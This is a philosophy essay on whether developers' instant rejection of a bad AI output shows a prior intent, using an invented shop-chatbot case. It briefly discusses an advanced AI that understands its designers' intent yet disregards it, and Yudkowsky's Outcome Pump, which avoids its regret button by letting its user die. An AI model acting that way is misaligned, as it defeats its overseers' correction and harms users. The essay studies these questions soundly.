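# Does rejecting a bad AI outcome on sight show that its developers already intended otherwise?

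## The question, and two ways to read an immediate rejection

People who build AI systems often find out what they object to by seeing the system do it. They recoil and say they never meant it to do that. Such a reaction is an on-sight rejection, a verdict that an outcome is unacceptable, made on first seeing it and without deliberating. If the developers knew at once that the output was wrong, it can seem that they must already have intended something else. Whether that follows is a question for the philosophy of mind as much as for engineering, and courts and psychologists have also faced versions of it.

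Popular accounts of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people want, tend to take the answer for granted. Quanta Magazine's column *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* (2022) starts with DWIM, short for "Do What I Mean", a command on an old Symbolics Lisp Machine. A programmer could type it after an error, and the machine would guess what the programmer had been trying to do, surprisingly often correctly. The column presents alignment as the same problem on a larger scale. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a "Genie Coefficient"* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that is asked for coffee and might buy a coffee plantation, which is "not remotely what you intended".

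That last phrase can mean two things. It may mean only that the person's intentions didn't include buying a plantation, which is plainly true. Or it may mean that the person intended the agent *not* to buy one, which is a much stronger claim about someone who has never thought about plantations. "We never meant that" is ambiguous in the same way.

An invented case will help to distinguish the two readings. A team at an online shop sets up a customer-service assistant and tells it to keep customers happy. In the first week, a man complains about a broken kettle that he didn't buy from the shop, and the assistant apologises and promises him a refund (output A). A woman waiting for news of a parcel mentions that she is about to put her retirement savings into a friend's untried restaurant, and the assistant warmly tells her to go ahead (output B). The next morning the team reads the logs and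 immediately rejects both outputs.

### The argument and its weak joints

Set out in steps, the argument from on-sight rejection runs like this:

1. The team rejected A and B immediately.
2. Nobody had to deliberate to reach the verdict.
3. So the team already held the standard that A and B violate.
4. So there was a determinate intent about such outputs, and the assistant missed it.

The first two premises are observations, and it does no harm to grant them. The trouble lies in the two inferences.

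Step 3 is the inference that, because the verdict came fast, its basis must have been in place beforehand. Some basis surely was, but a fast verdict can also be a new conclusion reached quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives an example. Someone who knows that there are eight planets will agree at once that there are fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on, and it is hard to suppose that the mind stores a separate belief for every number. One proposal is that a person implicitly believes whatever follows swiftly from their explicit beliefs. But swiftness comes in degrees, so the proposal gives no sharp line between what people already believe and what they could quickly work out. The verdict on A is one short step from "refunds are for things people bought". The verdict on B takes several steps, including that the restaurant is a bad bet and that a customer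 may take friendliness for advice, but an adult can work through them in a second or two as well.

Step 4 moves from a standard to an intent, and an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire helps in assessing that move. Nora wants a cup of tea now. She gets one but protests that it is not what she wanted, because it is stale, or laced with arsenic, or because a robber brought it. The entry uses the example to show how difficult it is to state exactly what Nora desired. Perhaps she wanted fresh, unpoisoned, honestly delivered tea all along. Or perhaps she just wanted tea and also wanted to stay alive, so the poisoned tea satisfied the first desire but conflicted with the second. In that case, her protest draws on a desire she had before the cup arrived, but that desire was not part of what she meant by asking for tea. The same could be true of the shop's team.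 It certainly wanted to avoid losing money and harming customers before it saw A or B, but it takes a further argument to show that those wishes were part of what it intended in telling the assistant to keep customers happy.

There are two ways to read the team's reaction. On the *detection reading*, on-sight rejection reflects an intent that existed before anyone saw the outcome. The team compares B with what it had in mind and finds a mismatch. On the *formation reading*, the team's intent is created, or a partial one completed, when it sees and rejects the outcome. Both readings fit everything an observer could see and hear, including the speed of the verdict and the words "we never meant that". They differ on what the team intended beforehand. A could be a case of detection and B a case of formation, even though the same people rejected both at the same time.

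### Having an intent and being ready to form one

What was true the evening before? There are three candidates, and much of the confusion around this question comes from running them together.

An *occurrent intent* is one that a person is consciously thinking of at the time. Nobody on the team was thinking about imaginary kettles or restaurant investments when the team wrote the instruction, so no occurrent intent excluded A or B, but the detection reading does not require one.

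It needs a *standing intent*, also called a dispositional intent, which a person has even while not thinking of it and which shows in how the person would plan, object and correct. Such states are ordinary. Ben, another figure in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire, wants new skates for two or three months but thinks about them only now and then. Intentions can be inactive in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) introduces "pure intending", intention with no step yet taken towards the act, through the case of a person who intends to write a book review but has not opened the book. Output A looks like a promising candidate for a standing intent. Suppose that the team budgeted on the assumption that every refund would have an order number, and that a manager once corrected a human agent who had paid out without checking. An intent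 to refund only real purchases would explain both facts, which predate the output.

A *disposition to form an intent* is weaker. It is a readiness to form an intent once someone presents a case, without yet having that intent. The philosopher Robert Audi drew a similar distinction between a dispositional belief and a mere disposition to believe. Output B may involve only this readiness. The team had made no plans about customers' savings and had never corrected anyone on the subject. Its members were decent people who would object when shown the case, and that is enough to produce the immediate rejection.

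Some philosophers dispute these distinctions, holding that only occurrent desires are real desires and that a standing desire is just a disposition to generate one. If the same is true of intent, then there was no earlier intent to detect, as the detection reading requires. The entry on desire replies that standing desires help explain things. For example, Nora notices a new tin of tea on her boyfriend's kitchen counter, and is delighted by it, because she already wanted to try new teas. One could say instead that whatever underlies her disposition drew her attention to the tin, but calling that a desire is closer to ordinary thinking. It therefore seems fair to ask the shop's team for something from before the output that the alleged intent helps explain. The team can provide this for A but would struggle to do so for B.

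The word "occurrent" is also somewhat loose. Bartlett (2017), in *Occurrent states*, complains that philosophers constantly rely on the distinction but have never spelled it out in detail. Bartlett rejects both of the usual accounts, one of which equates occurrent states with conscious ones, and proposes that occurrent states are active states. A desire could then be occurrent in someone who is unaware of it. The conscious sense is enough here, because the dispute is over whether someone has a standing intent or only a readiness to form one.

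### Three kinds of gap

Practical research on how people interact with computers has arrived at similar distinctions. Any instruction leaves details open, and a system has to settle them somehow. In *How Systems Treat Intent*, Ram, Kumaran and colleagues (2026) sorted these gaps into three kinds by what a system's design assumes about the person giving the instruction. By "intent" they mean the condition that someone's desire or intention places on what the system should bring about.

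A gap is *underconstrained* when different ways of settling a detail fit the person's intent equally well, so any reasonable choice will do. For example, when someone using Sonora, a tool for building three-dimensional soundscapes, asks by voice for a sound without specifying its volume or position, the tool fills in defaults. Whether the shop's assistant opens with "Hello" or "Good morning" is presumably another such gap.

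A gap is *underexpressed* when a person's intent already settles a detail but the person has not conveyed it. For example, a parent using Gensors, a system that watches for conditions a user describes, may know exactly what counts as a toddler "getting into mischief" and be able to point to an instance, but be unable to state the criteria. This matters for the detection reading because the team may have had an intent about refunds even if it never wrote down a rule, or could not phrase one.

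When the gap is *indeterminate*, the person's intent does not yet settle the detail, but they are not indifferent to it. If they were shown alternatives, they would accept some and reject others, and would form the missing condition as they chose. For example, a designer might start sketching without a fixed concept and move images around a canvas to discover what the design should be.

The team's rejection of B counts against the idea that B fell in an underconstrained gap, at least if B was a reasonable way of filling it, because the team turned out to care. It does not settle which of the other two cases applies. A person with an underexpressed intent will reject the wrong output, and so, by definition, will a person with an indeterminate one. Nothing in that definition requires the intent to form slowly. The central difficulty for the argument from on-sight rejection is that we would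 expect its first premise to be true under either reading.

Asking each team member separately what the assistant should have said might reveal more about what the team intended than the rejection did. For A, they would probably all answer that it should have looked for an order and politely declined. For B, one might want a warning, another a neutral change of subject, and a third a firm rule against discussing money. This disagreement would show that whatever they had in mind fell well short of settling what the assistant should do. It would not prove that they had no prior intent to exclude B, since people can rule something out without agreeing on a replacement.

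Ram and colleagues took the three kinds of gap in their taxonomy from philosophy and then applied them to the papers they reviewed. The underconstrained and indeterminate kinds rest on Michael Bratman's point that people commit to ends without settling every detail of how to reach them. Only the interface techniques listed under each kind came from the papers. To find those papers, the team searched eleven human-computer interaction venues for work published between January 2016 and August 2026 and found 1,352 records. Two of them screened the titles and abstracts independently and agreed to exclude 977. They removed another 182 after full-text review and added five papers they already knew of, for a total of 198.

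The authors also coded how each system treats intent, and they say outright that users' mental states cannot be determined from a paper describing a system. They report that indeterminate and underconstrained gaps make up a large part of the collection. This shows that designers often build for people who have not made up their minds, but it doesn't estimate how often people are actually undecided. The collection is also limited to open-ended work such as writing, coding and design, which is quite different from a shop's help desk.

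One of their observations does bear directly on the question. Across all three kinds of gap, systems tend to produce something first and ask the user to react to it. Some then treat a correction as a sign that they misread an intent the user already had. Others treat the user's choice as creating the intent, so that different options would have led to a different one, though the user's click may be identical in both cases. Ram and colleagues also warn of induced intents, where users come to believe that a system's suggestion was their own idea. If that can happen with suggestions people accept, we should also be somewhat cautious about a team's sincere memory of having always meant to rule out B.

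### What depends on the answer

The shop's remedy depends on whether the team already had an intent. If it did, the remedy is to communicate it better, either by stating the refund rule or by connecting the assistant to the order records so that it can infer one. If it didn't, somebody now has to decide what the assistant should do when a customer announces a bad plan. The kind of blame the assistant deserves also depends on the answer. An assistant that misses a settled intent has misunderstood the team, but "misunderstood" is a poor description if the team hadn't decided anything. Teams that reverse a deployed system face the same choice of remedy.

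The answer also matters to a larger argument about AI risk, which holds that an advanced AI could understand perfectly well what its designers intended and not care. This assumes that the designers already have an intent for the AI to understand. They do if the detection reading is right, but if the formation reading is right, the AI could at most know beforehand how they would react. Most of the worry remains even then, because a system that foresees its designers' rejection and gives it no weight is dangerous whether or not they have formed the intent yet. This version of the argument is still weaker, because if the reaction would vary with the alternatives people happen to see, an AI might correctly predict several different reactions, none of which would clearly count as *the* intent.

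Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), which did much to frame this discussion, gives some support to both readings. It imagines an Outcome Pump, a device containing a time machine that keeps resetting time until a specified outcome occurs. You are in a wheelchair, and your elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The Pump can't take instructions in English, so you hold up her photograph and set the Pump to make a reset less likely the further she gets from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air.

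Yudkowsky's comment, "You failed to ask for what you really wanted," expresses the detection reading. But he also writes that the brain holds no "specific, prerecorded statement" that blowing up the building is a bad idea, and that such a plan would never occur to a human rescuer. People have a large body of values from which they form a judgment when a case arises. Anyone rejects the explosion on sight, but he also raises questions that take longer to judge, such as whether saving your mother would be worth the loss of every copy of a Bach fugue, or whether a frozen head is a person. "What you really wanted" covers those cases only if read very loosely. In a note added in 2024, Yudkowsky explains that the essay is about how complex human values are, and so how much one would have to get a superintelligence to want, not about what it could fail to understand.

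The Pump has one safety feature, an Emergency Regret Button. Every goal automatically carries a reset probability of nearly 1 for any future in which the user presses it, so the Pump steers away from outcomes that would upset the user enough to press. The device is not sentient and has no model of anyone's intent, so a press has the same effect whether it reflects what the user wanted all along or a judgment formed that second. Because futures with a press are almost always reset, the Pump's choices depend mostly on how the user *would* react, which requires only a disposition to form an intent. Rejections can therefore steer a system usefully even when there was no prior intent.

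Button presses can also steer the Pump badly. In the story, a burning beam falls and kills you as you start to reach for the button. The Pump was selecting outcomes in which you don't press the button, and your death ensured that as surely as your mother's rescue would have.

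## What would make the intent a prior state

The Outcome Pump depends only on how its user would react. The detection reading also requires an intent that the shop's team already had on the evening before it read the logs. Robert Audi's *Dispositional Beliefs and Dispositions to Believe* (1994) distinguishes having a belief from being ready to form one. This distinction carries over to intention with one complication.

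### Recalling and concluding

In an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Eve believes that birds are cute, and a prompt will bring the belief back when she is thinking about something else. Someone with a mere disposition to believe has no belief to bring back yet. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2025) illustrates this with the number 112 in *Representational Realism and the Problem of Tacit Belief*. A whole number is divisible by 3 exactly when the sum of its digits is. The digits of 112 add up to 4, so 112 is not divisible by 3. Anyone who knows the rule can work this out in a moment, but most of them believed nothing about 112 until they did the sum. They were only disposed to believe that it is not divisible by 3, so they had to form the belief rather than retrieve it as Eve does.

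Schwitzgebel also considers whether precise timing could separate beliefs that people store from those they quickly derive. In his example, Cynthia has four bottles of Lucky Lager in the door of her fridge. She might store "there's beer in the fridge" and derive the part about Lucky Lager, or the reverse, and one could time her answers to questions about each. He doubts this would work, because the time it takes to process the words, and anything else that makes a question easier or harder, would also affect how quickly she answers. The same doubt applies to timing how quickly a developer rejects a bad AI outcome.

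Schwitzgebel goes further and argues that the distinction between stored and derived beliefs is false, at least for beliefs as closely related as these. We say that Cynthia believes there is beer in the fridge without caring which sentence, if any, her mind has stored. This gives some support to the detection reading of output A. If the team intended to refund only what the shop had sold, we can say that it intended no refund for this man's kettle, even though no one had thought about kettles. Output B is more like the number 112, since someone had to put several things together to reach a verdict.

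Everyone who applies the rule correctly to 112 will reach the same belief, but people who care about the same thing can form different intentions. A team that cares about its customers could go on to intend that the assistant warn them about bad investments, or that it change the subject, and either would be a reasonable way of caring. The team therefore partly chooses its intent, rather than only deriving it from what it cares about. This makes it riskier to credit people with an intent they were merely ready to form than with a belief they were ready to form.

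### What an intention does that a wish does not

Michael Bratman, in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats an intention as a commitment with effects we can look for. Suppose a woman decides to take the early train to Leeds tomorrow. Her decision settles how she will travel, so she stops comparing trains with coaches. It resists reconsideration, so she doesn't reopen the matter whenever she passes a coach station. It also constrains her other plans, so she can't sensibly agree to breakfast with a neighbour at nine. None of this would follow if she merely liked the idea of going to Leeds.

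Intentions can also be general. Ram and colleagues summarise Bratman as saying that personal policies are intentions meant to govern recurring situations indefinitely. They also cite Cohen and Levesque's formal version of his view, in which people keep a goal until they believe it has been achieved, cannot be achieved, or no longer matters.

A case that nobody has considered can have Bratman's marks only through a policy that covers it. Nobody on the team had asked whether the assistant might cheer on an investment in a restaurant, so nobody had settled the question, there was no decision to reconsider, and no plan depended on the answer. Saul Kripke's objection to dispositional accounts of meaning casts doubt on whether even a policy can cover cases its holder never thought of, but we can suppose for now that it can.

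The case for a prior intent is then strong for output A, because the refund policy that the team's budget and the manager's correction were based on has all three marks. For B, the obvious candidate is a policy of not harming customers, which the team may well have had. But that policy applies to B only if warm encouragement from a shop's chatbot counts as harm, and the team made that judgment after seeing the log.

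One way to check this without showing anyone B is to imagine that someone had proposed, the evening before, that the assistant congratulate customers on their big decisions. If the team already intended to rule out encouragement like that in B, somebody should have noticed a conflict. If everyone would have happily agreed, the supposed intent wasn't constraining their plans the way intentions do.

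### The simple test, and why it fails

A shortcut would be to say that a person had the intent if they would have rejected the outcome when shown it. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes tacit belief similarly. You had presumably never considered whether Ronald McDonald was president of the United States, but you would have agreed that he wasn't if asked, and in that sense you tacitly believed it.

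The shortcut is one case of a general theory of dispositions that Lewis (1997), in *Finkish Dispositions*, calls the simple conditional analysis. It holds that a thing is disposed at a given time to respond to a stimulus in a certain way if and only if it would respond that way if it underwent the stimulus then. Sugar, for example, counts as soluble because it would dissolve if someone put it in water. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine endorsed the analysis. Lewis thought C. B. Martin had decisively refuted it with a counterexample that circulated among philosophers for years before Martin published it in *Dispositions and Conditionals* (1994).

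In Martin's example, an electrical wire is live if it is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it, and this particular wire is dead. The wire is attached to a machine called an electro-fink, which detects when something touches the wire and instantly makes it "live for the duration of the contact", in Martin's words, which Hájek quotes in *Minkish dispositions*. The wire would conduct if a conductor touched it, so by the simple analysis it is live. But it is dead as long as nothing touches it, and the contact that was supposed to reveal whether it is live is what makes it live.

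The machine can also run in reverse, making a live wire go dead when touched. The wire wouldn't conduct if touched, so the analysis wrongly implies that it was dead all along. Lewis calls a disposition *finkish* if testing it would immediately make it vanish. The dead wire in the original example has a finkish *lack* of a disposition.

A developer can be in the same position as the dead wire. Suppose that one evening she has no intent about what the assistant should say to people with savings. The next morning she reads output B and, for the first time, considers the savings, the untried restaurant and the customer's trust together. She forms the intent that the assistant must not encourage such things, and immediately rejects B because of it. It was already true the evening before that she would reject B if she saw it, so the simple test wrongly implies that she had the intent then.

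The test can also miss an intent that existed. A colleague of hers might have decided months ago that the assistant should not discuss money, then changed his mind when he read B together with the customer's delighted reply and five-star rating. He would fail the test even though he had the intent until he saw the output. So a developer's calm acceptance of an output doesn't prove that nobody had intended otherwise.

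A sceptic might object to the timing. If the stimulus takes a while to change the thing, the old state should have time to show itself first, and if the change is instantaneous, the example is too strange to teach us much. Lewis replies that responses take time too, so a change partway through can still affect the outcome. The reverse machine could then be as ordinary as a fast circuit-breaker. The developer's case is even easier to accept, because the log stays on her screen for as long as she needs to form an intent and voice it.

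Shope (1978), in *The Conditional Fallacy in Contemporary Philosophy*, had already identified a more general mistake. People who analyse a statement with an "if" often forget that making the "if" part true can change whether the original statement is true. For example, suppose we say that a developer believes something if she would say yes when asked about it. She believes that nobody has asked her a question today, but asking her about it would make her lose that belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats Martin's wires as special cases of Shope's fallacy.

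Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen still defend the simple analysis. They hold that a dead wire attached to an electro-fink really is live in its present circumstances. Lewis answers that an exact duplicate of the wire, lying unattached in a drawer, is plainly dead, and two things that are exactly alike inside should have the same dispositions. But that answer doesn't help much with the developer, because her own values and reasoning produce the new intent, whereas the electro-fink is outside the wire. Choi denies that a fink can be inside the thing that has the disposition, while Ashwell (2010), in *Superficial Dispositionalism*, argues that anyone who accepts finks should accept internal ones.

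Even if the developer was disposed to reject B all along, a standing intent is more than a disposition to reject. Schwitzgebel, in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*, quotes Ryle's description of someone who believes that the ice is dangerously thin. Such a person objects when others deny it, but also skates warily, shudders, imagines disasters and warns other skaters. Objecting is only one of many signs of the belief, whereas the simple test treats one response to one prompt as the whole state.

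### Looking for the basis

Lewis's own remedy was to look for whatever in a thing would produce the response. A glass breaks when struck because of something about its structure, which he calls the causal basis of its fragility. In his revised definition, slightly simplified, a thing is disposed at time *t* to give a response to a stimulus if and only if it has some intrinsic property at *t* such that, if the stimulus came and the thing kept that property for long enough, the stimulus and the property would together cause the response. The property must also be a *complete* cause as far as the thing's own properties are concerned. *In defence of causal bases* (2008) calls this analysis "widely considered the most promising response" to Martin.

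The clause about keeping the property covers the live wire that goes dead when touched, since we are to imagine the wire staying as it was. The word "intrinsic" excludes help from outside. In Lewis's example, Willie is a weakling and a pacifist, but he is dangerous to mess with because he has a very big brother, who is the one with the dangerous disposition. Likewise, if only the shop's lawyer would have objected to B, the team can't claim the lawyer's objection as its own earlier intent.

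Lewis added the requirement of completeness to deal with a glass that has half of what it takes to be fragile and would acquire the other half only when struck. The half it already has would help to cause the breaking, but the glass isn't fragile beforehand. Something similar could easily happen at the shop. A developer cares about customers but has never noticed that people may treat a friendly chatbot's enthusiasm as advice. A colleague points this out, and she rejects B on the spot. Her concern for customers was there the evening before and helped to cause the rejection, but it wasn't enough to cause it without the colleague's remark. People who sincerely say "we never meant that" may be correctly remembering an old concern and mistaking it for an old intent.

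In another of Lewis's examples, a glass has one basis for fragility but would lose it and gain a different one when struck. The glass was fragile before and it does break, but its breaking does not manifest its earlier fragility. Suppose a manager at the shop had long intended to keep the assistant away from anything that might get the company sued. When he reads B, he forgets about lawsuits and rejects the output because he feels sorry for the woman. He had a relevant intent, but his rejection did not come from it.

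The repaired test needs one more condition, because general decency and quick thinking can also be a complete inner cause of rejection. Under a better version, the developer already had the intent if she was in some stable state that, without changing, would fully explain her rejecting the output, and that also explains how she planned and what she corrected. General decency explains why the team recoiled from B, but a team with quite different plans for its assistant would have been just as decent.

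Even then, several questions remain open. We can examine the structure of glass, but nobody can yet inspect a person for the basis of an intent, so we have to infer it from its effects. Lewis's definition also covers when a response has a basis, but not which bases amount to intentions. And the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two kinds of interference that the definition doesn't obviously handle. Packing material can stop a fragile glass from breaking without making it less fragile, which philosophers call *masking*. A tough styrofoam dish can break when struck because a man who hates the sound tears it apart, which they call *mimicking*. Similarly, a junior developer who objects to B may say nothing because her boss likes it, and another may call it appalling only because everyone else just did.

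### Between having an intent and lacking one

The answers so far have been that the team had the intent or that it didn't. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, defends a third answer for belief, that a person can be somewhere between believing something and not believing it. On his view, to believe something is to match, closely enough, a cluster of dispositions that we associate with the belief. These include dispositions to behave in certain ways, to have certain experiences, such as surprise, and to draw certain conclusions. People often have only some of them.

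Schwitzgebel gives the example of Ellen, who studied Spanish for four years at school. She readily agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine. But she has come across words like "anarquista", which can be masculine, and she uses them correctly when she speaks. If one of them came to mind she would withdraw the generalisation, though usually none does. Schwitzgebel thinks it isn't quite right to say either that she believes the generalisation or that she doesn't. Once we had described everything about how she is disposed to talk, think and react, there would be "no further facts to report", so the ​difficulty isn't that her mind is hidden from us. Nor is it that she is 60% confident.

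One common pattern he describes fits the shop's team well. People will often agree with a statement when asked about it, but can't produce it in answer to an open question and don't act on it without a cue. He knows the surnames of many college acquaintances in this way. If someone had asked the team the evening before, "Should the assistant encourage customers to gamble their savings?", everyone would have said no, but nobody would have mentioned savings if asked to list things the assistant mustn't do. The team had part of an intent to exclude B, but lacked the part that affects planning.

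A different mixture is possible if people's professed views conflict with their behaviour. Schwitzgebel's example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* is Juliet, a philosophy professor who argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent, but is more surprised by an insightful comment when it comes from a black student. The shop's team could be like her. Its members might immediately and sincerely denounce flattery whenever they see it in the logs, but still choose between versions of the assistant by customer ratings that reward flattery.

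Not everyone agrees that Juliet is an in-between case. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler identify belief with what governs a person's thoughtful responses, so for them Juliet believes in equality, and Gendler calls her contrary habits "aliefs". David Hunter's view gives more weight to how people act, and implies that Juliet does not believe in equality. Moore and Botterill (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, criticize Schwitzgebel's general theory but still find it natural to say that people in such cases believe something in some respects and not in others.

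Intentions can be treated this way too, because a person can settle a question at one level and leave it open at another. The team had decided that the assistant should treat customers well, but not what that required when a customer announced a risky plan. Whether we should say that the team "intended" to exclude B therefore depends partly on why we want to know. If a customer asks whether the shop stands by the assistant's encouragement, "No, we never intended that" is a fair reply. An engineer who wants to know what the assistant should have done instead needs to hear that the team hadn't decided.

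The middle answer shouldn't be used to credit people with whatever intent suits them. Dispositions hold only when other things are equal, so a team might explain away the missing plans by saying that it was short of time, and sometimes that will be true. Schwitzgebel suggests rejecting such excuses once they would make the original generalisation useless. If a team can explain away every sign that it lacked an intent, saying that it had one no longer tells us anything about how it would behave.

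### How much the rejection is worth

A small calculation shows how little an immediate rejection tells us about which reading is right. Set the in-between cases aside, and suppose that before hearing about the team's reaction we think it equally likely that its intent was standing and that it was formed on the spot. The other numbers are invented too. A team with a standing intent rejects the output immediately with probability 0.95, since a few people will be distracted or polite. A team without one still does so with probability 0.80, because the output is so obviously bad. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the intent was standing, given an immediate rejection, is

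(0.5 × 0.95) ÷ (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.80) = 0.475 ÷ 0.875 ≈ 0.54.

The immediate rejection raises the probability of prior intent only from 0.50 to 0.54, because a team that already had the intent is only about 1.2 times as likely to reject the output immediately (0.95) as a team that formed its intent on the spot (0.80). For the probability to reach 0.9, that ratio would have to be 9, so a team that formed its intent on the spot would have to reject the output immediately only about 11% of the time. That isn't believable for an output like B. It might be for a subtler one, such as an apology that is slightly too formal, which people without a settled view would probably have to think about. Immediate rejection is therefore weaker evidence of prior intent when the output is more outrageous.

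Now add a second piece of evidence. Before the team saw the output, colleagues who knew its plans predicted the verdict. Suppose that this happens with probability 0.9 if the intent was standing and 0.3 if it wasn't. If the two pieces of evidence are independent under each reading, then the calculation becomes

(0.475 × 0.9) ÷ (0.475 × 0.9 + 0.40 × 0.3) = 0.4275 ÷ 0.5475 ≈ 0.78.

Almost all of the increase comes from the prediction, which alone would have raised the probability to 0.75. If the colleagues had tried and failed to predict the verdict, the probability would have fallen to about 0.15. Assuming independence may overstate how much the rejection adds, because a verdict that colleagues can predict is presumably also more likely to occur.

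The starting probability also matters. Someone who initially saw a 20% chance of a standing intent would reach 23% after the rejection and 47% after the successful prediction. For B, where the team had no relevant plans, a low starting probability seems more reasonable than even odds.

### Five tests that do better than speed

A test is useful if its result would be much more likely under one reading than under the other. The problems with the simple test suggest where to look for such results.

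*Advance prediction* avoids the electro-fink because someone else predicts the developer's reaction to B without showing her the case. Asking her to predict it herself would make her think about B. The prediction also has to be hard to get right. Any stranger could predict that decent people will dislike B, so getting that right is little evidence of prior intent. It would be stronger evidence if a colleague who knew only the team's earlier plans could predict which of several borderline replies the team would accept, and what it would want the assistant to say instead.

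*Repetition* draws on Bratman's point that intentions persist and resist reconsideration. If the same people accept B's advice a month later, in a conversation about a friend's café, that is evidence against a standing intent. If they reject it again, that is weaker evidence for a standing intent than it looks, because an intent formed on first seeing B can last just as well as an older one, and people may remember what they said. A better test is whether their verdict on B is consistent with verdicts they gave on similar cases *before* they saw B. Experiments are needed to find out how stable quick verdicts are.

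*Independence of order* tests whether the way the outcomes were presented helped create the verdict. Half of the team could read B first, while the other half reads it after a series of cold, unhelpful refusals. An existing intent to exclude B should lead both halves to reject it, whereas an intent still being formed may depend on what readers compare B with. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar idea in David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's theory of dispositions, which proposes that a thing has a disposition if it would give the response in a suitable proportion of the possible cases in which the stimulus occurs. Critics object that nobody knows how to measure proportions among infinitely many cases. A team that tries four or five orders avoids this problem but learns correspondingly less. A verdict that changes with the order isn't conclusive, because a run of bad refusals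 might mask an intent that was there throughout.

*Agreement between colleagues* can mislead even when they answer separately, because they share a culture and a conscience with millions of other people and would agree about B on that basis alone. Their answers should therefore be compared with those of outsiders, perhaps the staff of another shop. If the outsiders reject B as uniformly as the team does and propose the same replacements, the agreement reflects widely shared values. If the team agrees on a point where outsiders are divided, its members probably settled something among themselves beforehand. Output A could show the second pattern, because some shops might well pay a small refund to keep a stranger happy.

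A *written trace* from before the output is the only one of the five that doesn't require anyone to judge a new case. It could be a budget line, a test that the team wrote for the assistant, or a message correcting an earlier mistake. Such a record can show that an intention was constraining plans before the output could have influenced anyone. A missing record is much weaker evidence against an intention, since the team may have had it without fully expressing it. The record also has to be specific, as the budget's assumption about order numbers is for A. For B, the launch plan might mention treating customers well, but almost any team would have written that, whatever it intended about customers' savings.

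## Whether one can have meant to exclude a case never thought of

The argument for a prior intent about output A assumed that a refund policy can cover a kettle nobody had thought about. Philosophers disagree about whether that is possible, and much of the disagreement goes back to a few short remarks in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). In one of them, which his editors printed with section 70, someone asks Wittgenstein to show the children a game. He teaches them to gamble with dice, and the other person objects, "I didn't mean that sort of game." Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have had the exclusion of dice in mind when making the request.

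Wittgenstein doesn't answer the question, but he clearly expects the answer no. Everyone would accept the objection as fair, yet nobody who asks for a game first thinks through the unsuitable ones. If excluding dice had required a separate thought, so would excluding knife-throwing, Russian roulette and everything else a parent would veto, and no one could finish giving the order. His earlier *Brown Book* has a similar case. One might think that a man who orders "Bring me a brick" means it as four words because his language also has sentences like "Take these two bricks away". Wittgenstein asks whether the man must have had those other sentences in mind at that moment or whether it is enough that he once learned them, and concludes that it doesn't matter.

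So the speaker can truly say that he didn't mean dice even if he had no occurrent intent to exclude them. That fits the detection reading, which requires only a standing intent. But the surrounding remarks make it less clear that he had even that. They concern the word "game", which according to Wittgenstein has no fixed boundary. We don't know where the boundary lies "because none have been drawn", though we can draw one for a special purpose. If someone else drew a sharp boundary, Wittgenstein adds, I couldn't recognise it as the one I had always wanted, since I hadn't wanted one at all. He compares my concept to a blurred picture and the other person's to a sharp one.

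The comparison supports both readings. A blurred red patch on a white page has no exact edge, but a point in the far corner of the page is definitely outside it. An intent can be vague in the same way and still exclude some things, and gambling lessons for children may well be among them. A card game played for matchsticks would be a borderline case, and a parent who vetoed it would be drawing a new line. Wittgenstein also imagines a picture whose colours run together so completely that any outline would be as good as any other. He thinks we are in that position when we look for definitions in ethics and aesthetics. This is a problem for the shop's team, because their best candidate for an earlier intent about output B was a general wish to treat customers well.

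### The pupil who writes 1004

Arithmetic should be a better case for prior intent than a request for a game. In section 185 of the *Investigations*, a pupil learns to continue a series by adding 2. He continues correctly up to 1000 and then writes 1004, 1008, 1012. When his teacher protests, he sincerely replies that he went on in the same way.

The teacher might insist that she already knew, when she gave the order, that the pupil ought to write 1002 after 1000. "Certainly," Wittgenstein answers in section 187, and she can also say that she meant it then. But he takes this to mean roughly that if anyone had asked her at the time what comes after 1000, she would have said 1002. He compares this to my saying that if a man had fallen into the water then, I would have jumped in after him.

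Those who believe in prior intent can point to the word "Certainly". Later in the book, Wittgenstein asks whether a teacher can correctly say that she meant the pupil to do such-and-such in a case she never thought of, and he replies that of course she can. We judge whether she did by such things as whether she has mastered the technique and taught it in the usual way. Similarly, someone who wants to play chess wants to play the game with all its rules, even if they don't go through them first. Wittgenstein says that the list of rules, the teaching of the game and the daily practice of playing it connect the wish to the rules. *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game* (Child 2024) defends a reading along these lines, on which a rule determines what a person has to do next without needing an interpretation.

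The same passage can also count against prior intent. The teacher claimed to have known something, and Wittgenstein replaces that claim with one about what she would have said. His comparison makes the new claim seem weaker, because I may be someone who would jump in after a drowning man, but it would be strange to say that I spent the morning intending to rescue him. In section 186 he remarks that it would be almost more correct to say that each step needs a new decision than that it needs an intuition. *Rule-following, compositionality and the normativity of meaning* (2002) draws the strong conclusion that we must stop thinking of rules as determining cases before speakers have met and decided them.

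The first reading fits the text better. Wittgenstein accepts what the teacher says but objects to a picture that tends to come with it, in which her mind "flew ahead" and took every step before the pupil did. Aalto-Heinilä's *Wittgenstein, Dworkin and Rules* describes how we say "No, I didn't mean that" to the pupil and are tempted to imagine that he would know how to continue if only he could see into our minds. The detection reading is weakest when it relies on this picture and treats the team as having compared B with something already complete in their minds.

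Without the picture, whether an order settles a step depends a good deal on training and practice. People who have learned to add all take the same step when told to add 3, and Wittgenstein says that for them the order completely determines every step. He contrasts them with people who react to the order "with perfect certainty, but each one in a different way". Certainty alone therefore doesn't show that the order had settled anything. The shop's team was certain about B too, but its members might have wanted three different replies in its place.

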